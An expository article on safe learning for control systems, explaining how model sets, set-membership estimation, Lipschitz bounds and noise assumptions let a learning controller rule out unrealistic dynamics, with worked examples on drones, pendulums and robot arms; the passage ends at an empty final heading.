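# Ruling out unrealistic dynamics in safe learning: how data, Lipschitz bounds and physical limits constrain a learned model

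## Why a safe learner must rule out some models in advance

Safe learning, a field that joins control engineering with machine learning, deals with controllers that learn how a machine behaves while running it and must keep it within fixed safety limits the whole time. Such a controller does not know the machine's true behaviour, so it works with a collection of candidate models and accepts an action only if the action is safe under all of them. If the collection held every conceivable behaviour, at least one candidate would predict a crash for any untried action, and the controller could never try anything new. Engineers therefore impose consistency constraints, which require candidates to agree with the measurements, with a known limit on how fast the behaviour can change, or with a known physical law. Candidates that violate these constraints are called unrealistic dynamics, and the controller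 can ignore them.

### A drone near the ground

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, had a small quadrotor learn to follow a vertical path close to the floor. The state x of such a machine is its height and vertical speed. The action u is the thrust of its rotors. The dynamics f are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the action, so that at each time step

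x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t),

where w is noise, such as a gust of air. Sensors add errors of their own. The safety limits are the set of permitted states, here all heights above the floor and below the ceiling. A policy is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state.

Engineers know some of a drone's dynamics before learning begins. Fisac and colleagues based their safety analysis on a simple model of the drone as a point mass and used learning to account for whatever that model missed. In the landing task of *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019), the unknown part is the ground effect, the change in a rotor's lift close to a surface. A learned model is an estimate of the dynamics f that the controller builds from recorded states, actions and the states that followed.

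### Safety during learning and safety at the end

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error to find a policy that earns more reward, and it reaches its best policy only in the long run. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that the policies used before then may break the machine or harm its surroundings. Their example is a self-driving car, which would learn a lot about its own handling from random commands but would almost certainly crash. Adding safety constraints to the training objective does not solve this problem. According to Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, such methods typically enforce the constraints only for the final policy.

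In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) include in the problem definition the stricter requirement that every intermediate policy be safe. The learner may not avoid a violation by stopping the trial just before it happens, so each action must leave some way to stay within the limits indefinitely.

Engineers have often worked around this demand. Fisac and colleagues give the examples of a helicopter with a pilot ready to take over, a sliding car on an empty test track and an aerobatic quadrotor inside a net. None of these arrangements works for a machine that operates among people. Training in a simulator avoids trial and error on the real machine, but small differences between the two can make the resulting policy work poorly.

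### Why one good model is not enough

The classical approach in control is to fit a single model to the data and design a controller for it. Milanese and Taragna (2005) point out in *H∞ set membership identification* that any fitted model is an approximation, so the controller may perform very poorly on the real machine or even fail to keep it stable. For this reason, control theorists turned from single models to sets of models.

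Suppose the drone is one metre above the floor, sinking at 2 metres per second, and full thrust would give it a net upward acceleration a, in metres per second squared. It would then need 2/a metres to stop. Data from flights higher up give a best-fit value of 3 for a, so the drone should stop within 0.67 metres and braking looks safe. But if values as low as 1.5 also fit the available information, the drone may need 1.33 metres and hit the floor. The best-fit value doesn't show how large its error might be, so it isn't enough to judge whether braking is safe.

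The remedy is to keep all candidate dynamics that the learner has not yet ruled out. These candidates form the model set, which papers also call the uncertain model, the plausible set or the feasible parameter set. In the example, it contains all accelerations from 1.5 to 4. For each state and action, the model set gives a transition set, which contains every next state that at least one candidate predicts. After a tenth of a second of full thrust, the drone's sinking speed could be anything from 1.6 to 1.85 metres per second.

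A model set is calibrated if it contains the true dynamics. Yang and colleagues describe an uncertain model directly by its transition sets, so their condition is that for every state and action, the true next state lies in the transition set. A check that holds for the whole transition set then also holds for the real machine. A calibrated set may be far larger than necessary, but a larger set makes the learner more cautious.

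### The safe zone

A state inside the limits is not yet a safe state. The sinking drone is still a metre above the floor, but under the slowest braking in the model set no thrust command can save it. Yang and colleagues therefore define safety for pairs of a state and an action. A set Z of such pairs is a safe zone (their term is "feasible zone") if it meets two conditions:

- every state that appears in Z respects the safety limits;
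- for every pair in Z, the whole transition set lies among the states that appear in Z.

The second condition guarantees that Z contains an action for whatever state the machine reaches next, so the machine can stay in Z indefinitely. Z specifies actions as well as states because only full thrust may be safe in a state near the edge. If two zones both meet the conditions, so does their union, since each state-action pair still leads back into its original zone. The union of all safe zones is therefore the largest safe zone under the given model set.

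A pessimistic planner accepts a plan only if it works under every model in the set, while an optimistic planner accepts it if it works under at least one. With accelerations from 1.5 to 4, an optimistic planner would accept the braking manoeuvre because the drone stops in half a metre in the best case, but a pessimistic planner would refuse it. Prajapat and colleagues show that if the model set is calibrated, every plan that passes the pessimistic test is safe on the real machine, and every plan that is safe on the real machine with a small margin passes the optimistic test.

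If more test flights at a safe height narrow the acceleration to between 2.5 and 3.5, the drone stops within 0.8 metres even in the worst case. Braking from one metre is then provably safe, although the drone itself has not changed. As learning goes on, the model set shrinks and the safe zone grows, because smaller transition sets fit more easily inside the permitted states. The safe equilibrium exploration algorithm of Yang and colleagues alternates between shrinking the model set and expanding the safe zone.

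### Why measurements alone do not suffice

The example relies on an unstated assumption that acceleration is the same near the floor as at a safe height. Flights at a safe height narrowed the prediction for flight near the floor only because of this assumption. Without some assumption about how the dynamics in different places are related, measurements in one place can't narrow predictions for another.

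Write z for a state-action pair, and let f be a candidate that matches exact measurements at the pairs z₁ to z_T. Then the function

g(z) = f(z) + c · ‖z − z₁‖² · ‖z − z₂‖² · … · ‖z − z_T‖²

matches them as well, since the added term is zero at every tested pair. At any untested pair the term is not zero, and a suitable choice of the constant c gives g any value whatever. If the drone has tried 50 and 60 percent thrust from a certain state, there is a candidate that agrees with both tests and sends the drone into the floor at 55 percent. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, state the general result: without assumptions on the function, the set of functions that could have produced the data is unbounded, even if the measurements are exact. The same holds for forecasts. In Milanese and Novara's *Set Membership prediction of nonlinear time series*,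 no finite bound on the prediction error exists until one assumes something about both the function and the noise.

Unless the learner rules out some models in advance, the transition set of every untested state-action pair is the entire state space, so a pessimistic planner can never add an untested pair to the safe zone. More data do not help, because any finite number of tests leaves some pairs untested. Berkenkamp and colleagues call this kind of safe learning "impossible without further assumptions".

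### How a safe zone can grow

Yang and colleagues give the point a formal version that covers even a learner with perfect knowledge of every pair inside its safe zone. Let Z be the largest safe zone under a first model, with transition sets F₁(x, u). Suppose the learner updates the model to F₂(x, u) and the safe zone can now grow beyond Z. Their Corollary III.1.1 then holds:

there are a pair (x, u) outside Z and a next state x′ in F₁(x, u) such that x′ is not in F₂(x, u).

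The update must have removed at least one possible next state for a pair outside the old zone, Z. Under F₂, the transition sets of all the pairs added to Z lie inside the enlarged zone. If the same were true under F₁, the enlarged zone would already have been safe under the first model, and Z would not have been the largest safe zone. So for at least one added pair, F₁ includes a next state outside the enlarged zone that F₂ excludes.

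A safe learner, however, can take measurements only inside Z, so it must use those measurements to rule out candidate dynamics in a region it has never visited. Yang and colleagues conclude that this is possible only if the dynamics have some form of continuity, so that nearby states and actions lead to nearby results.

That last step is an argument added to the corollary, which does not mention continuity, and it is slightly too strong because knowledge of a symmetry would also work. If an engineer knows that a car steers to the left exactly as it steers to the right, tests of left turns also show how the car behaves in right turns. Expansion strictly needs only some rule that relates behaviour outside the zone to behaviour inside it. Continuity is the rule to use when nothing so specific is available, and it suits a learner that expands outwards from the edge of what it knows.

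The learner also needs an initial model under which the largest safe zone is not empty, because otherwise it cannot collect any data. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that is safe in some small region. Engineers may derive this policy from a rough prior model.

### The Lipschitz constant

Continuity alone rules out very little. The function g above is smooth if f is, and it can still take any value between two tests. The learner needs a number that limits how steep the dynamics can be.

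That number is a Lipschitz constant L: an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change of its input. The dynamics f respect it if, for any two state-action pairs,

‖f(x₁, u₁) − f(x₂, u₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖(x₁, u₁) − (x₂, u₂)‖.

If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, two state-action pairs that are 0.1 apart lead to next states at most 0.2 apart. After one exact test at the edge of the safe zone, the learner therefore knows that any untested pair 0.1 away leads to a state within 0.2 of the measured result. It can discard a model that matches the test but jumps by 10 over the same distance, because that would require a slope of 100.

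The value of the Lipschitz constant L has to come from outside the data, because no finite set of measurements can prove it correct. Two exact measurements can only show that L is too small, by differing more than it permits. Milanese and Novara point out that all assumptions of this kind have the same limitation, since later data may contradict an assumption that fits all the data so far. Yang and colleagues advise choosing an L no smaller than the true one, since an overestimate only keeps more candidates in the model set. However, Fisac and colleagues describe a dilemma for any safety analysis that rests on a model. Wide bounds shrink the safe zone and restrict what the controller can learn, but if the bounds don't include the true behaviour, the safety guarantee may not hold.

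### Certain and probable guarantees

How firmly the learner can exclude a candidate model depends on the noise. If the noise has a known bound, the learner can rule out with certainty any candidate that would need noise above that bound to explain a measurement. For linear systems, Xu and Li (2024) note in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* that the true parameters are guaranteed to stay in the model set as long as the noise stays within its bound, without any statistical assumptions about the noise.

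Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an error of any size is possible and the data cannot rule out any candidate model with certainty. The learner can only construct a set that contains the true model with a chosen probability 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk of failure. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set by limiting the overall spread of the noise across the whole record instead of the size of each error. *Probabilistic Optimal Estimation and Filtering under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the bounds sought by set-based methods "hard bounds" and the statistical ones "soft bounds".

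Many learning controllers use a probabilistic band around a central estimate. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the plausible models are all functions f with |f − μ| ≤ βσ, where μ is the estimate, σ is its uncertainty at each state and action, and β is a scaling factor. Prajapat and colleagues build such a band with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an estimate and an uncertainty at every input.

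The guarantee of Brändle and colleagues holds separately for each length of data record. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true dynamics lie in the model set at all updates together. A controller that relies on its model set at every step needs this joint guarantee, because a separate one percent risk of failure at each of a hundred updates could, in the worst case, make failure at some update certain.

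### Origins of set-based estimation

Estimating a set of possible answers predates learning controllers. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, assumed only bounds on the magnitude or energy of the errors, and estimated the state of a linear system by a region instead of a single point. The smallest such region is usually impractical to compute, so Schweppe's algorithm tracks an ellipsoid that always contains the true state. Schweppe wanted to follow an evasive target, whose manoeuvres obey no convenient statistics. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *Recursive state estimation for a set-membership description of uncertainty*, covered both limits on the total energy of the disturbances and separate limits at each instant. Both papers assumed that the dynamics were known and the state was uncertain. From about the mid-1980s, by Milanese and Taragna's account, researchers applied the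 same reasoning to the dynamics themselves, under the name set membership identification. Milanese and Novara then removed the need to assume a formula for a nonlinear system by keeping every function that respects a bound on its slope and fits the data to within a noise bound. They tested the method on systems including a water heater and a car's suspension.

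## Discarding models that contradict the measurements

Measurements rule out a great deal at untested points when an engineer knows the formula for the dynamics and lacks only a few of the numbers in it. For a pendulum driven by a motor, mechanics supplies the formula, and the unknown numbers depend only on the length of the rod and the mass at its end. Each candidate model is one choice of these numbers, and the engineer discards the choices that contradict the measurements. Control engineers call this method set-membership estimation. Because the same numbers apply at every angle and speed, a measurement at one angle and speed narrows the predictions at all others. If any function could be a candidate, the measurements would rule out nothing at untested points.

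### Intersecting strips

Take a system with one state variable, and suppose the formula is

x(t+1) = θ · φ(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ w̄.

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, φ is a list of known functions of the state and action, called features, and w̄ is the noise bound. The features may be nonlinear. The pendulum's features, for example, include the sine of its angle. Only the parameters have to enter linearly. If Θ₀ is the range of parameters that the engineer considers possible at the start, the model set after T measurements is

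Θ_T = { θ in Θ₀ : |x(t+1) − θ · φ(x(t), u(t))| ≤ w̄ for t = 0, …, T − 1 }.

Each measurement gives one condition, and the parameters that satisfy it form a strip between two parallel lines (or planes, if there are more than two parameters). The model set is the part of Θ₀ where all the strips overlap. Each new measurement adds a strip, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. The true parameters lie in every strip, because for them the difference inside the bars equals the noise w(t), which stays within the bound.

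The simplest case has one parameter, *a*, which lies between 0 and 2. The next state is *a* times the current state, plus noise of at most 0.1. Suppose the learner observes three steps.

| Observed step | Values of a that fit this step | Model set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 2 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.09 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

In the first step, the noise can have changed the result by up to 0.1 either way, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.0. In the second, 2a lies between 1.6 and 1.8, which halves the range for a to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the third step rules out no more values.

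The smaller model set gives smaller transition sets, even at states the learner has never visited. Before any measurement, the next state from state 5 could be anything from −0.1 to 10.1, but after the second step it must lie between 3.9 and 4.6.

### Why some measurements teach nothing

The third measurement was useless because the state was too small. At state 0.1, changing a from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the next state by only 0.01, and the noise can be ten times as large. In general, a strip has width 2w̄/‖φ‖, so smaller features give wider strips.

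The direction of the strips matters too. Suppose the next state is ax + bu plus noise of at most 0.1, with a and b both between 0 and 1. From state 1, the learner applies action 1 and observes a next state of 1.0, so a + b lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If the learner keeps choosing an action equal to the state, every further strip runs parallel to this one. The data then narrow the range of a + b but can't separate a from b, and a = 1, b = 0 fits as well as a = 0, b = 1. A single test with the opposite action separates them. If action −1 leads from state 1 to 0.2, a − b lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The two strips cross, leaving a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5.

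Persistent excitation is the requirement that the data keep supplying information in every direction of the parameter space. Recent work uses a probabilistic form of it. There must be positive constants s and p such that, for every direction v of length one and at every time t,

P( |v · φ(x(t+1), u(t+1))| ≥ s, given everything up to time t ) ≥ p.

In other words, whichever combination of parameters is still uncertain, the next measurement has at least probability p of being informative about it.

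Good control makes this requirement harder to meet, because a controller that holds a machine steady at its target produces small, repetitive data, like the third measurement in the table. Xu and Li note that guaranteeing excitation alongside a controller's other goals is often hard. The usual remedy is to add a small random perturbation to each action, which is enough for linear systems if the controller keeps them stable.

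In a nonlinear system, random actions may never produce the data needed to rule out wrong values of a parameter. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the next state is a · f(x − 4) + b · u plus noise, where f is zero for negative inputs and rises smoothly for positive ones. The random actions are at most 2 and the noise is at most 1, so a state that starts at zero never exceeds 3. The term with a is therefore always zero, and the data contain no information about a, however much is collected. The model set still contains the true system, but its range of values for a never shrinks.

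Musavi and colleagues prove that random perturbations do suffice if all the features are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents each of them near every point. Polynomials, sines, exponentials and the standard equations of a pendulum or a drone all qualify. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the intuition in an earlier version of the work, *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*. An analytic function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere, so the machine can learn something about every parameter wherever it is. The theorem also requires noise and perturbations that don't jump between a few fixed values. In one of the 2026 counterexamples, noise that is always either π or −π keeps the sine of the state at zero, so two of the parameters can never be learned.

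### How fast the set shrinks

In the one-parameter example, suppose every measurement starts from state 1. Each measurement then gives an upper limit on a that exceeds the true value by w + 0.1, so the best upper limit comes from the measurement whose noise was closest to −0.1. If the noise is uniformly distributed, the closest of T noise values is on average 0.2/(T + 1) away from −0.1. The best lower limit is, on average, equally far below the true value, so the model set has an average width of 0.4/(T + 1), or 0.004 after 99 measurements.

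The standard alternative is least squares, which picks the value of a with the smallest sum of squared errors and draws a confidence region around it. Least squares averages the noise, so its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With the same 99 measurements, a 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.023 wide, nearly six times the width of the model set. Halving the width takes twice as much data with set-membership estimation and four times as much with least squares. The model set shrinks faster because it depends on the few measurements with the most extreme noise.

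The fast rate therefore requires noise that comes close to its assumed limits. If the engineer assumes a bound of 0.12 and the noise never exceeds 0.1, both limits on a stay at least 0.02 away from the true value, and the set never becomes narrower than 0.04. The fast rate also requires random noise, although the set is guaranteed to contain the true value even if the noise is not random. As Brändle and colleagues point out, a disturbance proportional to the features can look like a change in the parameters. If the disturbance always equals 0.05 times the state, a looks 0.05 larger than it is, however much data the engineer collects.

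*Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) gave the first convergence rates for linear control systems that hold for a finite amount of data, rather than only in the limit. Control systems had been harder to analyse than ordinary regression because each state depends on the noise in earlier steps. The paper's rate of about 1/T assumes that the possible noise values fill a box with equal sides, so every component has the same bound. Xu and Li object that this excludes many real cases. In a power grid, for instance, renewable generation may vary much more at one location than at another. Enclosing the noise in a larger box doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the noise may then never reach the edges of the box.

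Xu and Li extended the analysis to noise confined to any convex set. If the set has flat sides and the noise is uniform or a truncated Gaussian, the diameter of the model set is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

n_x · n_z / (ξT),

where n_x is the number of state variables, n_z is the number of state and action variables together, and ξ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the shape of the noise set. For noise spread uniformly over a ball, their bound is (n_x · n_z / T) to the power 2/(n_x + 1). With three state variables this is already no faster than the 1/√T of least squares, and with more it is slower. The reason is geometric: a thin slice at the edge of a ball has much less volume than a slice of the same thickness along a flat side, so the noise rarely comes near the limit. The bound for balls is probably too pessimistic, however. When Xu and Li simulated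 a linearised model of a Boeing 747, noise from a ball gave only slightly worse results than noise from a flat-sided set. Their simulated model sets also tended to be smaller than the 95 percent confidence regions of least squares.

Later work extended the 1/T rate beyond linear systems. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) shows that roughly 1/ε measurements are enough to reach accuracy ε in systems where the action multiplies the state. Musavi and colleagues prove the rate for analytic nonlinear systems that remain stable, with bounded noise that reaches its limits. They also compare four methods on a simulated pendulum with two unknown parameters, measured every hundredth of a second. The table gives the average effort needed to reach a relative precision of one in ten thousand.

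| Method | Measurements | Pendulum time | Running time of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 160,000 | 27 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Least squares with planned exploration | 41,000 | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Exact set-membership estimation | 3,500 | 35 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Simplified set-membership estimation | 4,500 | 45 seconds | 17 seconds |

The averages come from only five runs per method, and the results vary considerably between runs. The comparison also somewhat favors least squares. For the two least-squares methods, Musavi and colleagues counted the measurements needed until the actual error was small, which nobody could check on a real machine with unknown parameters. For the set-membership methods, they counted until the whole model set was small, which the learner can observe.

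### Keeping the computation manageable

The last column of the table shows that the exact method took 187 seconds to process 35 seconds of motion, so on that computer it could not have kept up with a real pendulum. *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) describes the model set of a linear system as the set of solutions to linear inequalities. Every measurement adds two inequalities for each state variable, and each inequality can add a flat side, or facet, to the set. After 3,500 measurements there may be 7,000 inequalities per state variable. Many are redundant, but finding out which ones takes computation.

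One solution is to keep only a selected subset of the measurements, known as a coreset. Dropping a measurement can only enlarge the model set, so the true model stays inside. Another solution is to enclose the exact set in a simpler shape. For the seven unknown parameters of the drone that Musavi and colleagues simulated, a box takes 14 numbers to describe and an ellipsoid takes 35, however long the drone flies. The shape must contain the whole exact set, because otherwise it might exclude the true model, so it also includes some candidates that the data have ruled out.

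Storing the remaining parameter values as a simple shape can lose a lot of information. In the example with two parameters, the first measurement showed that a + b lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The smallest box around that strip is still the full square, because each parameter can take any value from 0 to 1 if the other is chosen to match. If the learner stores only the box after each measurement, the second measurement leaves a between 0.1 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.9. Processing both measurements together gives the smaller box found earlier, with a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5.

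*Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) uses this kind of joint processing. The method fixes the directions of the facets in advance, so the model set always has the form Hθ ≤ h, where the matrix H never changes and only the offsets h move. At each step, the computer pushes each facet inwards as far as the previous set and the last several measurements allow:

new h_i = the largest value of H_i θ over all θ in the previous set that fit the last N measurements.

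Each facet requires one linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The sets remain nested and converge to the true parameters under persistent excitation. The simplified method in the pendulum experiment also uses a polytope with fixed facet directions. It needed nearly 30 percent more measurements than the exact method but less than a tenth of the running time.

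### Planning with the model set

Engineers use these sets mostly in model predictive control. A predictive controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. The robust version plans for the worst case among the models in the set. In the adaptive scheme that *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) builds on, the controller also discards any models that don't fit the latest measurement before making each new plan. This leaves fewer models to guard against as time goes on. If a fault changes the machine, however, old and new data may contradict each other and leave the set empty.

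In *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a robust controller that builds its model set only once, from recorded data. They tested it in simulation on a robot arm in which a motor turns a link through a springy joint. The state is the angles and speeds of the motor and the link. The features are these four variables and the sine of the link's angle, so the model has 24 unknown numbers. The model set came from 25 recorded steps, with disturbances of at most 0.01 in each state variable.

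Ideally, the controller would choose the actions that minimise the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared motor commands under the worst model in the set. Wei and colleagues call this problem intractable and simplify it in two ways. The controller considers only actions of the form u = KZ(x), where Z(x) is the list of features and K is a table of gains, and it minimises an upper bound on the worst-case sum. At each step, it solves a semidefinite program, which is similar to a linear program but harder to solve and has conditions on whole matrices. Wei and colleagues prove that if the program has a solution at the first step, the state stays within its limits from then on and settles in a small region around the target. The proof doesn't cover limits on the motor command, which they leave to future work.

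Over 50 simulated runs, the robust controller had an average cost of 3.50. A controller with fixed gains, computed once from the same data, had a cost of 5.62. A predictive controller that used a single least-squares model reached 3.71 and needed a third less computing time. In ordinary operation, the model set improved only slightly on a good single estimate. Its main benefit is a proof that covers every model consistent with the data.

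The design isn't yet ready for a real robot, because solving the program took 0.13 to 0.15 seconds per step and the robot needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. With only 10 recorded steps, the program had no solution. Surprisingly, performance also declined when the data record became very long. Wei and colleagues suggest that long records contain more runs in which the uncontrolled arm diverged, and that these runs make their description of the model set less accurate. The exact intersection cannot grow with more data, so the decline must come from the approximations or the numerical solution.

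The simulations also show that the results depend on the choice of formula. When Wei and colleagues replaced the sine in the feature list with a cosine, some state variables no longer settled at the target. Set-membership estimation can only find the best numbers for the formula it is given, so the guarantee fails if no choice of numbers describes the machine.

### Noise without a hard limit

If the noise is Gaussian, no strip has a safe width, so Brändle and colleagues replace the strips with a single condition on the whole record. For one state variable, with the noise scaled to a variance of 1, their model set after N measurements contains every θ for which

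(1/N) · Σ (x(t+1) − θ · φ(x(t), u(t)))² ≤ (1 + κ/√N)².

The constant κ depends on the accepted risk δ. The average squared noise is close to 1 in a long record, and κ is large enough that this average exceeds the right-hand side with probability at most δ. The set therefore contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, and a controller that stabilises every model in the set stabilises the real machine with at least that probability.

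For Gaussian noise and a risk of 5 percent, κ is about 3.7. The limit on the average squared error is 1.88 after 100 measurements and 1.08 after 10,000. In the one-parameter example with this larger noise, if all the measurements start from state 1, the set typically extends about 0.94 to either side of the least-squares estimate after 100 measurements and 0.28 after 10,000. A hundred times more data makes the set only about 3.4 times narrower, while a least-squares confidence interval would become ten times narrower.

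This matches a general result by Brändle and colleagues, who prove that the squared distance from the least-squares estimate to any point in the set shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as N to the power −1/4. In their simulation of a nonlinear system with three unknown parameters, ten thousand times more data reduced the volume of the set about a thousandfold, or tenfold in each direction, which agrees with the bound. With unbounded noise, then, set-membership estimation loses its speed advantage and converges more slowly than least squares.

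Brändle and colleagues defend the method because their set works with nonlinear features, whereas the faster confidence region in their comparison applies only to linear systems. Existing methods for robust controller design can also use the set directly. If the engineer has underestimated the noise, the set becomes empty in the long run, which warns of the mistake.

The new set might not shrink at every step, either. The permitted total of squared errors grows with each measurement, so a candidate that was just over the limit after 100 measurements can return to the set if it predicts the next one well. An action that the controller had accepted as safe may then fail a later test. The controller could keep the sets nested by intersecting each new set with all the earlier ones, but the true parameters would then have to lie in every set, and the 1 − δ guarantee covers only one set at a time.

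## How a Lipschitz bound limits behaviour at untested points

Engineers need a formula for the dynamics that they trust before they can intersect strips, and many machines have no such formula. In those cases, they can use Milanese and Novara's method, whose model set contains every function consistent with the Lipschitz constant L and the noise bound. A short formula gives the range of values these functions can take at any untested input.

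### The Lipschitz envelope

Take one output at a time, such as the drone's vertical speed after the next time step. At the input z_t, which consists of a state and an action, the learner measured the output y_t with an error of at most w̄. The true value f(z_t) therefore lies within w̄ of y_t. Between z_t and any other input z, the function can change by at most L times the distance, so

y_t − w̄ − L · ‖z − z_t‖ ≤ f(z) ≤ y_t + w̄ + L · ‖z − z_t‖.

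Each measurement gives one such interval, and f(z) must lie in all of them. The tightest limits are therefore

upper(z) = the smallest value of y_t + w̄ + L · ‖z − z_t‖ over all measurements,

lower(z) = the largest value of y_t − w̄ − L · ‖z − z_t‖ over all measurements.

The band between these two curves is the Lipschitz envelope. If the noise acts on the machine itself, as a gust of air does, the next state can lie up to w̄ outside the envelope, so the transition set has to include that margin.

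Suppose an engineer is testing a machine with a single dial. The engineer measured a response of 0 at setting 0 and 0.5 at setting 1, and each reading is off by at most 0.05. The response must never exceed 1.8, and the engineer wants to try setting 2.

| L | Range allowed by the reading at 0 | Range allowed by the reading at 1 | Envelope at setting 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −2.45 to 2.45 | −0.75 to 1.75 | −0.75 to 1.75 | allowed |
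| 2 | −4.05 to 4.05 | −1.55 to 2.55 | −1.55 to 2.55 | refused |

The reading at setting 1 sets the upper bound at setting 2 for both values of L because it is closer. With L = 1.2, the response can be at most 0.5 + 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.75, which is just below the limit. With L = 2, it could reach 2.55, so the engineer may go no further than setting 1.625 and has to approach setting 2 in smaller steps. Between the two tested settings, both readings limit the response. At setting 0.5 with L = 1.2, the reading at 0 allows −0.65 to 0.65 and the reading at 1 allows −0.15 to 1.15, which leaves −0.15 to 0.65.

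The same formula shows when the assumptions contradict the data. The two readings differ by 0.5, and noise can account for at most 0.1 of that, so L must be at least 0.4. If the engineer assumes L = 0.3, the reading at 0 implies that the response at setting 1 is at most 0.35, while the reading at 1 implies that it is at least 0.45, so no function fits both readings. Milanese and Novara use this test to map which combinations of L and the noise bound are consistent with the data. A larger noise bound permits a smaller L, since noise can then explain more of the difference between readings.

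### When point-by-point checks are exact

The formula compares a candidate value with each measurement separately, which is quick. For a single output, these separate comparisons are enough to ensure that some function with the same bound L fits both the candidate value and all the measurements. This follows from a theorem that Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney published independently in 1934. If a function is known at some points, and no two of its values there differ by more than L times the distance between the points, it can be extended to the whole space with the same L.

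The envelope's upper curve is itself an extension of the data. It is the minimum of the cones y_t + w̄ + L · ‖z − z_t‖, each with slope L, so it is nowhere steeper than L. At every tested input, it is at most y_t + w̄ and, unless the data contradict the assumptions, at least y_t − w̄. The upper curve therefore fits all the measurements and belongs to the model set. The lower curve also belongs to the set, as does any weighted average of the two, so a function in the set can take any value inside the envelope at a chosen input. In the example with L = 1.2, the upper curve passes through 0.05 at setting 0, 0.55 at setting 1 and 1.75 at setting 2. A real machine could behave this way, so lowering the limit of 1.75 requires more data or stronger assumptions. Milanese and Novara prove that the same holds for functions without kinks, which can come arbitrarily close to the envelope.

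This holds for one untested input at a time. The response could be 1.75 at setting 2 or −0.87 at setting 2.1, but no function in the model set takes both values, because they differ by 2.62 and L allows a difference of only 0.12 between these settings. A planner that assumes the worst value separately at every step therefore guards against some combinations that cannot occur.

The next state of a machine usually has several components. If L limits the Euclidean distance between outputs, each exact measurement restricts the output at an untested point to a ball instead of an interval, and a candidate value must lie in all the balls. A theorem by Mojżesz Kirszbraun, also from 1934, shows that for every such value, some function defined on all inputs takes that value, matches the measurements and satisfies the same bound L. The theorem requires that the measurements are consistent with L and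 that distances between inputs are also Euclidean.

With other distances the guarantee can fail. Suppose L = 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate. The inputs (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are all 2 apart. If the three outputs form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, they pass every pairwise check. The input (0, 0) is at distance 1 from all three inputs, so its output would have to lie within 1 of all three corners of the triangle. Even the centre is 1.15 away from each corner, so no such point exists, and no function that satisfies the bound fits the three measurements.

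Noise also makes the checks inexact when there are several outputs. Suppose the learner measures the same input twice and gets (−0.05, 0) and (0.05, 0), with errors of at most 0.05. The true output must then be (0, 0). At a nearby input where L allows a change of 0.1, the output must lie within 0.1 of (0, 0). Checking each reading separately, however, allows any value within 0.15 of both, including the impossible value (0, 0.14). Allowing these extra values doesn't endanger safety, but it makes the learner more cautious. Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, measures the difference between two outputs by their largest component, so the theorem for single outputs applies to each component and the checks are exact again.

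### Predictions from the middle of the envelope

A planner also needs a single best prediction. Lipschitz interpolation provides one by taking the middle of the envelope. At setting 2 with L = 1.2, it predicts 0.5 with an error of at most 1.25. Milanese and Novara prove that no other estimate has a smaller guaranteed error.

Calliess calls a broader version of the method "kinky inference", because the prediction has kinks where the tightest limit switches from one measurement to another. This version can also use known limits on the output. If the dial machine's response can't be negative, the envelope at setting 2 shrinks to between 0 and 1.75. The bounds can also take the form L · d^α, where d is the distance and α is at most 1. Such bounds cover functions like the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero and so has no Lipschitz constant there.

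The computation consists of distances, additions and comparisons, so Calliess suggests that even a simple microcontroller could run it. In simulations of an F-4 fighter aircraft prone to unwanted rolling, a controller that used the method, with L estimated from the data, tracked its target more accurately than controllers based on Gaussian processes or neural networks.

Engineers also limit the steepness of neural networks. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a 2026 survey, reports that networks limited in this way have helped establish stability guarantees in practical applications. The limit prevents the learned model from changing abruptly between data points, but how far the real machine can depart from the model still depends on the machine's own L.

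### Why distance and dimension loosen the envelope

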